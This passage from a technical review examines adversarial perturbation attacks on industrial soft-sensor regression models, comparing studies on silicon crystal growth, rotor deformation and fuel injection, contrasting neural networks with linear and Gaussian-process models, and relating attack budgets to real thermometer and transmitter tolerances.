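Guo and colleagues developed the momentum attack as an improvement on the knowledge-guided attack and call it more powerful, although it caused less error. Both attacks aim to bring the network's estimates close to those of the mechanistic model, and the momentum attack did this better. The average difference from the mechanistic model's estimates was 0.0002 after the momentum attack and 0.0009 after the knowledge-guided attack.

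These distances also show roughly how accurate the mechanistic model was. Under the momentum attack, the network's estimates were on average 0.0031 from the true values and 0.0002 from the mechanistic model's estimates. If all these averages cover the same samples, the mechanistic model's MAE must lie between 0.0029 and 0.0033. The same calculation for the knowledge-guided attack gives a range of 0.0032 to 0.0050. The two ranges overlap at about 0.0032, nearly three times the network's error on clean data.

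The momentum attack therefore moved an accurate network's estimates almost all the way to those of a less accurate model, so the resulting MAE of 0.0031 is close to that model's own error. The same attack would have caused less error if its target had been a better mechanistic model. The result is only a lower bound on how far the network's estimates can be moved.

IDAO gives a better indication of how far the network's estimate can be shifted. If the clean and attacked averages cover the same samples, the average shift is at least the difference between the two MAEs and at most their sum. This range is 0.0102 to 0.0126 for IDAO and 0.0019 to 0.0043 for the momentum attack. The estimate can therefore be shifted more than twice as far as the momentum attack shifted it, though IDAO may have needed a larger budget to do this.

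A targeted attack may not use its whole budget either. In the small three-input network from the section on FGSM and PGD, a step of 0.0025 in every input changes the estimate by 0.01. If the estimate starts at 0.30 and the target is 0.405, the estimate reaches 0.40 after ten steps and overshoots to 0.41 on the next. It then alternates between these two values, so no input moves more than 0.0275 from its original value.

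Something similar may have happened in the knowledge-guided attack on the silicon model. Guo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The average was mostly between −0.5 and −0.1, so the gradient often partly reversed. They interpret this as an unstable search, which momentum corrects. Overshooting the target would also reverse the gradient, and in that case more steps would not increase the error.

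Guo and colleagues report the MAEs without units and do not state the normal range of V/G. The error under IDAO is large compared with the network's usual error, but the width of the normal range determines whether that error would make a good crystal look defective or a defective one look good.

### Rotor deformation

A second study from the same university, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, published online June 2026), estimates the thermal deformation of a rotor, probably in the air preheater of a power station boiler. The table gives the undefended network's MAE under three of the attacks from the silicon study and under KAGAN, which uses a generator network instead of a substitute model's gradients.

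| Attack | Clean MAE | MAE under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 0.0391 | 0.0421 | 8% |
| KAGAN | 0.0326 | 0.0375 | 15% |
| Knowledge-guided | 0.0341 | 0.0415 | 22% |
| Momentum | 0.0329 | 0.0446 | 36% |

These increases are much smaller than those in the silicon study, and the attacks rank differently. IDAO caused by far the largest error in the silicon model but the smallest increase here.

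Part of the reason is that the table covers only small perturbations. In the proposed defence, a detector rejects samples with larger perturbations, and a retrained network handles the small ones that detectors tend to miss. The detector classified samples with at least 98.42% accuracy for all four attacks. If IDAO does most of its damage with larger perturbations, as the silicon result suggests, the table would omit its most damaging samples. The result tables also do not give an epsilon for "small" perturbations, so the increases cannot be converted into an error per unit of perturbation.

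The same undefended network has a clean MAE of 0.0391 in one row and 0.0326 in another, so the normal samples evidently differ between rows. This gap of 0.0065 is larger than the increase in MAE under IDAO (0.0030) or KAGAN (0.0049). If the clean and attacked samples within a row also came from different records, some of the increase could be due to the choice of samples rather than the attack.

The rise in MAE can also be much smaller than the shift in the estimates. If the network's clean errors were normally distributed around zero with an MAE of 0.0391, an attack that raised every estimate by 0.019 would increase the MAE only to 0.0421, the value measured under IDAO. The shift would be about six times the rise in MAE, because improvements in many estimates that were too low would partly offset the added error in the others. IDAO could well produce this pattern, because it changes the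 output without regard to whether the estimate is too high or too low.

This effect is weaker in the silicon study because the network's error on clean inputs was much smaller than the shifts. A shift several times larger than the existing error moves nearly every estimate either past the true value or further away from it, and the MAE rises by almost as much as the estimates move.

### Fuel injection: an exact worst case

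Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) made the most complete measurement in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*. They trained a virtual sensor, another name for a soft sensor, to estimate how much fuel a vehicle engine receives during an injection. Its inputs are a sequence of readings from one instrument and a single reading from another. The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, small enough to run on an engine controller, and they trained it on 20,000 samples.

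Wong and colleagues scaled all the inputs and the output to the range 0 to 1. They based the perturbation budgets on the noise they observed in the instruments, allowing 0.01 for each reading in the sequence and 0.001 for the single reading. They had full access to the network and attacked it with PGD, taking ten steps, each a quarter of the budget.

They also calculated the exact worst case by mixed-integer linear programming. This method represents each ReLU as an on-off switch and searches for the combination of switch settings and readings that gives the largest error. A solver can rule out most combinations without testing them individually. The calculation took 15 to 20 minutes for the 1,000 test samples, or about one second per sample.

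The table gives the mean relative error, which is the absolute error as a percentage of the true value, averaged over the test samples. The random perturbations are uniform within the same budget.

| True quantity (scaled) | Clean | Random | PGD | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 15.96% | 22.89% | 119.03% | 125.43% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 8.17% | 9.94% | 46.94% | 48.39% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 4.52% | 5.70% | 28.15% | 28.89% |
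| 0.6–0.8 | 2.87% | 3.77% | 19.39% | 19.82% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 2.53% | 3.13% | 14.74% | 15.14% |
| All | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |

PGD produced an error of 43.88%, about 96% of the worst-case error of 45.63%. This suggests that gradient attacks come close to the worst case on small ReLU networks at small perturbation budgets. It is weaker evidence about the silicon network, which has five hidden layers and was tested with a momentum attack that allowed changes five times as large.

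The percentage error rises far more at low fuel quantities, mostly because the error is divided by a small true value. The worst case raises it by 109 percentage points in the lowest band and by 13 in the highest. Multiplying each increase by the quantity at the band's midpoint gives a rough absolute shift, which is 0.11 × full scale in both of these bands and 0.12 in each of the three between them. The network is therefore about equally sensitive across its whole range, as a nearly linear model would be.

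A shift of 0.12 from a budget of 0.01 means that the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to about 12, if the single reading with a much smaller budget contributes little. The sum was 4 for the small three-input network. When a soft sensor uses many readings from one instrument, an attack can combine many small effects, even though it can move each reading by only 1% of its range.

Random perturbations raised the mean relative error by only 2 percentage points, compared with 39 for worst-case perturbations. This comparison exaggerates the difference because random shifts partly cancel existing errors. If the random shifts are independent of those errors and both are roughly normal, the table implies a typical random shift of about 0.017 in every band, so the worst-case shift is about seven times the typical random one, not 18 times. A ratio of seven is still well above the limit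 for a model with only a handful of inputs.

Wong and colleagues use the worst case as a specification, that is, a limit on the error that holds for any pattern of noise within the budget. They do not expect anyone to attack a fuel injection sensor. To lower the limit, they also trained a network of the same size to minimise a bound on its worst-case error. This reduced the exact worst-case error to 16.51% and the implied shift from about 0.12 to 0.02, but raised the clean error from 6.61% to 10.78%. Adding random noise to the training data helped much less, leaving the worst-case error at 35.07%.

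A neural network with 32 hidden units therefore does not have to be as sensitive as the original network was. But the more robust network was clearly less accurate on ordinary data, so some of the removed sensitivity was probably useful.

### Why the results disagree

The fuel injection network's error grew almost sevenfold in the worst case. The momentum attack raised the silicon model's error by a factor of 2.6, although its perturbation limit was at least five times the fuel network's. In the rotor study, the momentum attack raised the error by 36%. These figures do not show that the fuel network was the most sensitive, because the experiments measured different things.

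Wong and colleagues used the gradient of the model they were testing, while the silicon attacks used the gradient of a substitute network. Inputs whose gradients have the same sign in both networks add to the shift in the original's prediction, and the others subtract from it. If the inputs with matching signs account for 80% of the L1 norm of the original's gradient, the attack achieves 80% − 20% = 60% of the worst-case shift. With eight equally influential inputs, one wrong sign reduces the shift to 75% of the worst case, and four reduce it to zero.

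Models with similar accuracy can have different gradient signs. The two thermometer models discussed earlier were almost equally accurate, but an attack computed on the averaging model would shift the output of the (4, −3) model by only a seventh of the worst-case amount. A transfer attack is likely to miss this kind of spurious sensitivity because two separately trained models may not share it.

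In Guo and colleagues' silicon attacks, both networks used the same inputs, the same type of activation and 10,000 training samples. These similarities favoured the attacks, so the loss of effectiveness from transfer may have been modest. Guo and colleagues had the original network, so they could have measured this loss directly by running a white-box attack on it.

The aims of the attacks also differ. Wong and colleagues searched for the largest error relative to the known fuel quantity. The knowledge-guided and momentum attacks searched for estimates close to those of a mechanistic model, so their errors depend partly on that model's accuracy. When such an attack causes little error, the soft sensor may be insensitive, or the mechanistic model may be accurate.

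The silicon and rotor studies were mainly about retraining networks to resist these attacks, and each reports a retrained network with a lower error under attack than on clean inputs. After ordinary adversarial training, the silicon network had an MAE of 0.0034 on clean inputs and 0.0017 under the momentum attack. The defended rotor network had an MAE of 0.0338 on clean inputs and 0.0136 under the same attack. A worst-case perturbation can never reduce the error on the same samples, because leaving the readings unchanged is always within the budget. Either the clean and attacked samples differ, or the perturbations were not the worst case for the retrained networks.

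One possible explanation is that the perturbations contain information about the quality variable, because their direction depends on how the substitute's estimate compares with the mechanistic model's. A network trained on many of them could learn to recognise their pattern and use it to improve its estimate. It would then do well on this attack without becoming less sensitive to a new one.

Differences in scale make it impossible to rank the processes by sensitivity. The momentum attack raised the silicon model's MAE by 0.0019 and the rotor model's by 0.0117. The rotor model's increase is about six times as large, but the silicon model's is larger relative to its clean error. The absolute increases are comparable only if both outputs use comparable scales, and the relative increases depend on the clean errors, which differ by a factor of about 27. The fuel injection results are easier to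 interpret because the output runs from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.12 is 12% of the full range.

Random variation in training adds further uncertainty, as it did in Nguyen and Raff's repeated runs. The silicon results come from one original network and one substitute. Different starting weights might change both the original network's true sensitivity and how well the substitute reveals it.

The results are also hard to check because each process has its own data. Guo and colleagues offer the silicon data on request, and Wong and colleagues collected their own engine data. None of the four processes (ammonia synthesis, silicon crystal growth, rotor deformation and fuel injection) is a benchmark that many soft sensor papers share, such as the debutanizer or the sulfur recovery unit. With shared data, several groups could attack the same model at the same budget and test whether the disagreement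 comes from their attacks or their networks.

The debutanizer, with seven inputs, and the sulfur recovery unit, with 20, would be useful to test together. Both are small enough for an exact worst-case calculation on a network like that of Wong and colleagues, and the sulfur model's delayed readings would show how much stronger an attack becomes when it changes the same variable at several times. A melt index model would test the effect of scarce training data. The silicon and fuel injection networks learned from 10,000 and 20,000 samples, while polymer plants, like the refinery in Bratislava, depend on occasional laboratory analyses. Networks trained on a few hundred samples could have much larger spurious gradients, and the experiments on data-rich processes provide little evidence about them.

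## Direct comparisons of deep, linear and Gaussian-process models

No published experiment appears to have attacked PLS, a Gaussian-process model and a deep network on the same soft sensor data. The industrial studies in the previous section attacked only neural networks. The closest evidence comes from astronomy, brain-signal analysis and chemical engineering, where researchers have attacked at least two types of model on the same data. Deep networks were more sensitive in several of these comparisons, but not all.

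### Stellar spectra

Astronomers use regression models to estimate a star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition from its spectrum, a record of its brightness at thousands of wavelengths. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, Huang, Martin and colleagues attacked a linear regression, a Bayesian neural network called AstroNN and a quadratic model called The Cannon.

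The linear regression and AstroNN predict a star's properties directly from its spectrum. The Cannon works in the opposite direction, using a quadratic function to predict a spectrum from a star's properties (*An Application of Deep Neural Networks in the Analysis of Stellar Spectra*, 2017). To estimate a new star's properties, it varies them until the predicted spectrum matches the observed one as closely as possible. Models that predict the inputs this way are called generative.

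Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to 1,000 spectra from the APOGEE survey, with budgets from 0.001 to 0.02. At a budget of 0.01, the ratio of RMSE under attack to RMSE under random perturbations was 6.92 for the linear regression, 6.93 for AstroNN and 4.50 for The Cannon. They ranked AstroNN as the least robust and The Cannon as the most robust, and suggested that generative models may be less vulnerable because of their causal structure.

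The gap of 0.01 between AstroNN and the linear regression is far too small to rank them. More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure how far an attack moves the estimate. Doubling every coefficient of a linear model doubles the shift from both the attack and the random noise, so the ratio stays the same. If the random noise moves each reading up or down by the full budget, the two thermometer models from the theory section have nearly equal ratios, 1.41 for the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and 1.40 for (4, −3), but an attack can shift the second model's estimate seven times as far.

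There is still good reason to expect generative models to be less sensitive. A generative model of the two thermometers would predict both readings from a single quality value and find the value that fits them best. Both readings respond to that value in almost the same way, so they get almost the same weight. No quality value would make the thermometers disagree, so the fit treats a disagreement as unexplained error. *Deep learning of multi-element abundances from high-resolution spectroscopic data* (2018) notes that The Cannon, a generative model, assumes that stars with similar properties have similar spectra, whereas a direct network assumes that stars with similar spectra have similar properties. Testing this explanation would require comparing the shifts themselves at equal accuracy.

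The attacks were also fairly weak. With thousands of inputs, linear theory allows ratios above 50. One would expect a ratio of 7 if about 50 equally influential wavelengths carried the whole gradient. *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019), a blog post about the same project, conjectured that standard regressions would be very sensitive to particular pixels, but Huang and colleagues left single-pixel attacks for later work. They write that their attacks were much less successful than those on image classifiers, and they don't consider the question settled.

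### Brain signals

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) used a more direct measure in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, searching for the smallest change to a brain recording that would raise a model's estimate by 0.2. They compared a ridge regression with a network that had two hidden layers of 50 units. Both models estimated either a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from the signal's power in two frequency bands at each electrode.

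Each model was tested both on the person it was trained on and on a person who was not in the training data. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation, so a smaller number means a more sensitive model.

| Test | Clean RMSE, ridge | Clean RMSE, network | Change needed, ridge | Change needed, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, same person | 0.129 | 0.145 | 6.75 | 3.70 |
| Drowsiness, new person | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
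| Reaction time, new person | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

For drowsiness in the same person, iterated FGSM needed a change of about 7 for ridge regression but less than 2 for the network. The network was therefore more sensitive in three of the four tests.

The reaction-time result in the same person is this study's best evidence that networks have more spurious sensitivity. The network needed an input change only about half as large as ridge regression did, and it was less accurate, so its extra sensitivity did not improve its estimates. For drowsiness, the network was more accurate, so some of its sensitivity may have been necessary.

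However, the training data mattered more than the type of model. When the reaction-time models were trained on other people's data instead of the test subject's, the change needed fell 14-fold for ridge regression and sevenfold for the network. The largest difference between the two model types in any test was about fourfold. A few people whose models hardly responded to the signals could have inflated the same-person averages, but the ridge penalty probably also contributed. Meng and colleagues kept it at 0.1 throughout, and a fixed penalty shrinks the coefficients less when there are more training samples.

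Perturbations computed on the ridge regression also worked on the network, and vice versa, so the two models must have been sensitive to some of the same input changes. Random noise never raised either model's estimate by 0.2, even when it was larger than the successful attacks.

### Chemical processes

Ukwuoma, Cai and colleagues compared five models in *Security Concerns for Using Deep Learning Models in Predicting Hydrogen Production*, presented at a conference in December 2023. The data come from 30 gasification experiments, which turned mixtures of rubber seed shells and plastic into gas at high temperature. The models estimate the percentage of hydrogen in the gas from the temperature, two particle sizes and the percentage of plastic.

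Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The k-nearest-neighbour model averages the results of the four most similar experiments. Support vector regression, like a Gaussian process, adds up weighted similarities to training points. The deep model is a small network with hidden layers of 16 and 3 units and 135 adjustable parameters for 30 experiments.

Ukwuoma and colleagues attacked all five models with FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS (an attack based on numerical optimisation), using budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their reported RMSE hardly changes even where the mean squared error does, so the table below gives the square root of the mean squared error under FGSM.

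| Model | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.99 | 3.11 | 3.96 | 3.80 |
| XGBoost | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.94 | 3.68 |
| Support vector regression | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.72 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 3.40 | 4.34 | 4.90 | 3.70 |
| Network | 2.34 | 2.54 | 2.78 | 5.20 |

Their conclusion that the network was particularly sensitive holds only for budgets of 0.4 and above, where its RMSE rose by a larger percentage than any other model's. At 0.1, the attack raised the nearest-neighbour model's RMSE by 28% and the network's by 8%. At 0.1 and 0.2, the network had the lowest error under attack of the five models.

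None of these budgets is small. The study divides each input by its maximum, which is 900 °C for temperature, so the smallest budget, 0.1, allows a change of 90 °C. That is 22.5% of the 500 to 900 °C range covered by the experiments, compared with 5% in the silicon crystal study. The largest allows a change of 720 °C, which could turn a reading of 900 °C into 180 °C. No model had any data near that temperature, so the errors at large budgets mostly show how each model extrapolates. Predictions from trees and nearest-neighbour averages can't go outside the range of output values in the training data, while a network's can.

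The clean errors make the comparison even less useful. The study's figures imply that always predicting the average hydrogen percentage would give an RMSE of 3.54. Support vector regression did slightly worse than this, and XGBoost and nearest neighbours did only slightly better. Support vector regression looks robust because it hardly responds to its inputs. The data are also very noisy. At least seven experiments with identical recorded inputs gave between 38.6% and 49.9% hydrogen, which is almost the full range of the dataset.

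The attacks also appear not to have worked properly. The nearest-neighbour model's error falls when the budget rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but a true worst-case error can't fall as the budget grows. This model's estimate changes in steps, like those of the tree models, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction. The basic iterative method and L-BFGS did not change any model's error at any budget. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM, which clearly affected the network, so this result points to a mistake. Ukwuoma and colleagues call it unusual and list incorrect implementation as a possible cause. Their study therefore provides almost no evidence about small perturbations.

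Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos give clearer support for the claim about networks in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their tests on simulated data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical engineering test problem, neural network regressors tended to be more vulnerable than linear ones, but also more accurate on normal data.

Some evidence from classifiers points the other way. *Adversarial Example Attack Analysis of Low-Dimensional Industrial Control Network System Dataset* compares seven types of model on data from a natural gas system. A recurrent neural network resisted transfer attacks best, ahead of logistic regression, a decision tree and a convolutional network. Because these were transfer attacks, the recurrent network may be more sensitive than this result suggests.

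### Missing comparisons: Gaussian processes and near-infrared calibration

None of these comparisons includes Gaussian-process regression. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) say that the vulnerability of Bayesian predictive models, which include Gaussian processes, is underexplored. They propose gradient attacks that aim either to move the point estimate or to change the whole predictive distribution.

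Engineers value the Gaussian process's predictive variance as a warning that an estimate may be unreliable. *Killing four birds with one Gaussian process* (2018) cites earlier attacks on Gaussian processes which showed that this uncertainty is not a reliable defence. A small perturbation may not trigger the warning. With seven inputs, a budget of 0.05 per input can move the readings by at most 0.13 in the L2 norm. If the length-scale is 1 and the readings started at a training point, their similarity to that point is still 0.99, so the variance stays low.

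Near-infrared calibration would be another good place to compare PLS with networks. Chemists use it to estimate composition or other properties from the light that a sample absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths, and PLS is a standard method. With so many inputs, the worst-case shift in the estimate could be much larger than the shift from random error. For both PLS and networks, the worst-case shift is at most √401 ≈ 20 times the typical one on a diesel fuel dataset with 401 wavelengths, compared with 2.6 times for the debutanizer.

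No gradient attack on a PLS near-infrared calibration appears to have been published. The nearest work is *Vibrational spectroscopy can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, which deceives machine learning models by adding synthetic peaks to Raman and infrared spectra. Adding a few peaks is a different kind of change from slightly shifting the signal at every wavelength, so the result gives little evidence of how PLS would compare with a network.

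*Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026) compares PLS and ridge regression with convolutional networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained for tabular data, on 66 datasets without adversarial attacks. TabPFN had strong average accuracy, but its advantage shrank on unusual spectra and on samples outside the calibration range, where the classical methods remained competitive. This is consistent with flexible models being less dependable away from their training data, but it is only indirect evidence about attacks, because unusual spectra are not worst-case perturbations.

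### Is it depth or tuning?

Those who think deep models are inherently more sensitive can point to the brain-signal and Tennessee Eastman results. A plausible mechanism is that networks can fit the noise in their training data, which may require steep responses to small differences between samples. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* examines whether networks that fit their training data exactly, which can still predict well on new data, also predict well when someone perturbs the new inputs. Its title indicates that fitting the data exactly makes them less robust.

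Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an industrial example of the closer fit in *PLSaoNET*. They estimated the iron content of ore slurry from laser-generated spectra, using 285 inputs and 300 laboratory samples, and repeated the fitting on 100 random splits of the data. The table gives the average RMSE in percentage points of iron. The last row is a network that starts from the weights of a PLS model.

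| Model | Training RMSE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| PLS | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Network, random start | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Network, PLS start | 0.45 | 1.06 |

The randomly initialized network fitted the training data much more closely than PLS but was only slightly more accurate on the test data, so much of the extra fit was probably to noise. But the network initialized with PLS weights had both the closest fit and the best test accuracy, so a close fit alone doesn't prove that a model has learned spurious responses. Sun and colleagues did not attack the models.

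One objection is that these comparisons set a carefully constrained linear model against a loosely constrained network. Changes in training alone have altered a network's sensitivity by more than the difference between model types in the brain-signal study. Gupta and colleagues reduced the worst-case shift of their wine network sevenfold by limiting the norms of its layers, and Wong and colleagues reduced that of their fuel injection network about sixfold but made it less accurate. Ridge regression's sensitivity changed 14-fold between training sets, so linear models vary just as much.

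Even rankings by accuracy depend on tuning. *Near-Infrared Hyperspectral Imaging Applications in Food Analysis* (2025) revisits a comparison in which PLS had been more accurate than convolutional networks. Different preprocessing and modified networks narrowed the gap, and averaging several networks then beat both a single PLS model and a matching group of PLS models. Researchers in these studies tuned for accuracy rather than insensitivity, so a ranking by sensitivity depends even more on incidental choices.

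The PLS-started network could help separate the two explanations. Unlike random weights, weights taken from PLS contain no arbitrary response to combinations of readings that never occur in the training data. If a PLS start greatly reduced the worst-case shift in the same architecture, the starting weights would cause much of the sensitivity that people attribute to depth.

On present evidence, neural networks fitted in the usual way are often more sensitive than linear models. The direct comparisons do not show whether depth is the reason or how either type ranks against Gaussian-process regression.

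### A fair test on public data

Researchers could settle much of this dispute with the debutanizer and sulfur recovery datasets, which are public and small. Each model should receive the same inputs, scaled with the same training data. The test data should come from a separate block of time. Debutanizer samples are six minutes apart, so a random split would put near-copies of the test samples in the training set and make an overfitted model look accurate.

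Experimenters usually tune each model once and compare the tuned versions. Fitting each type with many settings and plotting the worst-case shift against clean error would be more informative. If the networks have larger shifts than PLS and Gaussian processes even at the same clean error, the type of model matters. If the curves overlap, the difference comes from tuning.

| Model | Settings to vary | How to find the worst-case shift |
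|---|---|---|
| PLS | Number of latent variables | Exact calculation from the coefficients |
| Gaussian process | Length-scale and noise variance | PGD upwards and downwards, checked against formal limits |
| Network | Weight decay, stopping time, depth and starting weights | PGD upwards and downwards, with an exact calculation for small ReLU networks |

All the attacks should be white-box, because a transfer attack would make whichever model least resembled the substitute look more robust. Testing budgets of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale would show whether the shift in the estimate grows in proportion to the budget. At each budget, the experimenters should also apply many random perturbations that move every reading up or down by the full amount. If any of these shifts an estimate further than the attack did, the attack has missed the worst case.

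The sulfur recovery model needs an extra test because it uses each of five variables at four times. Suppose a linear model's coefficients for one variable at these times are 3, −1, −1 and −0.5. Changing the four values independently by up to ε can shift the estimate by as much as 5.5ε, but adding ε to all four shifts it by only 0.5ε. Reporting both results would show how much of the sensitivity depends on errors that vary from one moment to the next.

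The models need to be trained repeatedly for a fair comparison. In one of Sun and colleagues' data splits, PLS had a lower test RMSE than the randomly started network (1.03 against 1.06), but the network did better on average over 100 splits. A single fit could just as easily reverse a ranking by sensitivity. Networks need several sets of starting weights for each training set. PLS always gives the same model on the same data, so measuring its variation requires refitting it on different blocks of the record, and the other models should use the same blocks. Repeating the test with only one or two hundred laboratory values would bring it closer to refinery conditions.

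The experimenters could separate necessary from spurious sensitivity using a criterion from *My definition of an adversarial attack* (2019), another blog post about the astronomy project. It counts an attack as successful only if the perturbation is at right angles to the expected gradient and moves the estimate much further than an equally long step along that gradient. For the two thermometers, the expected gradient weights both readings equally, so the perturbation has to raise one and lower the other by the same amount. The (4, −3) model responds seven times as strongly to this as to an equal rise in both readings, and the averaging model doesn't respond at all. In a real column, the expected gradient would have to come from process knowledge, such as a simulation.

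The results should give the shift and the clean error side by side, in units of the quality variable. Suppose PLS has a clean RMSE of 0.15 percentage points of butane and a worst-case shift of 0.05, while a network has a clean RMSE of 0.08 and a shift of 0.10. The network is twice as sensitive, but its RMSE under attack is at most 0.18, compared with up to 0.20 for PLS. The same table should include the negative control in *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History*, which only averages recent butane values, because its clean error would show how much accuracy a completely insensitive model loses.

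## How test perturbations compare with real instrument errors

An epsilon of 0.05 has no physical meaning until someone converts it into degrees, bar or tonnes per hour. If a column temperature spanned 80 °C in the training data and was scaled from 0 to 1, this epsilon lets the reading change by up to 4 °C. A working industrial thermometer has a much smaller error than that, though a faulty one may be off by as much.

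### Thermometers

Many plants use platinum resistance thermometers, which infer temperature from the electrical resistance of a platinum wire or film. Lopardo and Iacomini (2021), in *Guide to Secondary Thermometry*, give the tolerances in the international standard IEC 60751. A class A thermometer may be wrong by up to 0.15 °C plus 0.002 times the temperature, and a class B thermometer by up to 0.3 °C plus 0.005 times the temperature. At 100 °C the tolerances are 0.35 °C and 0.8 °C, so a 4 °C perturbation is about 11 times the class A tolerance and five times the class B one.

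These tolerances apply to thermometers without individual calibration. Calibration can reduce the error to within 0.05 °C between −80 and 450 °C, and the perturbation is 80 times that limit.

A constant error does no harm to a soft sensor if it was present during training, because the model learned from the same wrong readings. The harm depends on how much the error has changed since then. Replacing a thermometer can change it suddenly. If the old class B instrument read 0.8 °C low at 100 °C and the new one reads 0.8 °C high, the input jumps by 1.6 °C although both are within tolerance. Recalibrating a thermometer that had drifted before training has a similar effect, since the corrected readings no longer match the training data.

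Drift is usually slower and smaller. Lopardo and Iacomini describe tests in which thermometers returned from the field for yearly calibration had generally drifted by less than 0.005 °C per year. In a harsher test, which kept 47 thermometers almost continuously at 320 °C for 18 months, 63% stayed within ±0.2 °C, and the rest drifted abnormally or failed. OIML's *Platinum, copper, and nickel resistance thermometers* (2003), a recommendation from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, allows a class B thermometer's reading at 0 °C to change by up to 0.3 °C after 500 hours at the extremes of its operating range.

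A slow response can cause a larger error than any of these. Thermometers in pressure vessels sit inside a protective tube, and their time constant may be a minute or two. If the process warms steadily by 1 °C per minute, a thermometer with a two-minute time constant reads about 2 °C too low. Training data taken mostly from steady operation contain few such errors.

### Pressure and flow transmitters

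Emerson's *Rosemount 3051* (2023), the data sheet for a common pressure transmitter, gives an installed performance of 0.14% of span, the range of pressures the transmitter is set to measure. This range may be much wider than the range in the training data. A transmitter set for 0 to 10 bar has an error of up to 0.014 bar. If the training data cover the whole 10 bar, an epsilon of 0.05 is 0.5 bar, or about 36 times this error. If the pressure in the training data stayed between 4 and 5 bar, the same epsilon is 0.05 bar, or about 3.6 times the error.

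Long-term drift narrows the gap further. Emerson specifies a change of up to 0.2% of the upper range limit over ten years. For an instrument with a limit of 20 bar, that is up to 0.04 bar, or 80% of the 0.05 bar budget. These are the manufacturer's figures for an instrument that is working properly.

Many flowmeters measure the pressure drop across a restriction in the pipe and take its square root, so their accuracy depends on the flow. A pressure error of 0.14% of full scale causes a flow error of 0.14% of full scale at half flow, but 0.7% at one-tenth flow, which is about 7% of the reading itself. An L-infinity budget allows the same change at both flows, so a budget that is about right at one-tenth flow is about five times too large at half flow.

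### The effect of scaling

Rare excursions in the training data affect min-max scaling much more than standardisation, because min-max scaling divides by the range. The table applies an epsilon of 0.05 to three hypothetical training records for a thermometer near 100 °C, where the class B tolerance is 0.8 °C.

| Training record | Range | Standard deviation | Budget, min-max | Budget, standardised |
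|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the range | 80 °C | 23 °C | 4.0 °C | 1.2 °C |
| Steady, with rare excursions | 80 °C | 4 °C | 4.0 °C | 0.2 °C |
| Steady throughout | 20 °C | 4 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.2 °C |

With min-max scaling, a few unusual readings raise the perturbation budget from 1 °C to 4 °C, even though the thermometer and normal operation haven't changed. With standardisation, the budget for either steady record is a quarter of the class B tolerance, so a thermometer that meets its specification could be wrong by more than this budget.

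The same problem arises with min-max scaling when a temperature is tightly controlled. If the temperature varied by only 2 °C in the training data, an epsilon of 0.05 is 0.1 °C, but replacing the thermometer could change the reading by several times that. A single epsilon can therefore overstate one instrument's errors and understate another's in the same model.

### Noise, drift and coordinated changes

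A more realistic test gives each instrument its own perturbation budget. For example, the inputs of the small three-input network from the section on FGSM and PGD could be temperature, pressure and flow. The temperature sensor's class B tolerance of 0.8 °C is 0.010 of an 80 °C range, and the pressure transmitter's error of 0.014 bar is 0.014 of a 1 bar range. If the flow varies between 40% and 60% of full scale, an error of 0.14% of full scale is 0.007 of that range.

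The network's gradient is (1.4, −1.8, −0.8), so the worst combination of these errors shifts the estimate by 1.4 × 0.010 + 1.8 × 0.014 + 0.8 × 0.007 = 0.045. With a budget of 0.05 for every input, the shift was 0.20. More than three-quarters of that shift came from the part of each perturbation that exceeds the instrument's specification.

Errors of the same size do different amounts of damage depending on how they arise:

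- **Noise.** If the three budgets are the standard deviations of independent random errors, the estimate typically shifts by 0.029. Averaging 25 successive estimates reduces this to 0.006.
- **Drift in one instrument.** If only the pressure reading drifts by its full 0.014, the estimate shifts by 0.025. Averaging does not help, because the error is the same every time.
- **A coordinated change.** The shift of 0.045 requires all three errors to reach their limits with the right signs.

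A coordinated change shifts the estimate more than drift in one instrument does, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. In a model with 20 equally influential inputs and equal budgets, the coordinated shift is 20 times as large. Real errors can have a common cause, such as a weather change that affects several transmitters, but there is no reason for their signs to match those of the model's gradient. If all three readings in the example rose by 0.01, the estimate would fall by only 0.012, because the temperature error would partly cancel the other two.

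A single broken instrument can still cause a larger error than a coordinated perturbation within a small budget. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by engineers from industry and universities, lists pressure taps plugged by fouling or cold weather among the reasons soft sensors fail. A plugged tap can leave the reading stuck while the real pressure changes. If the pressure falls by 0.3 of its range, the small network's estimate is wrong by 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54, nearly three times the worst-case error for a budget of 0.05.

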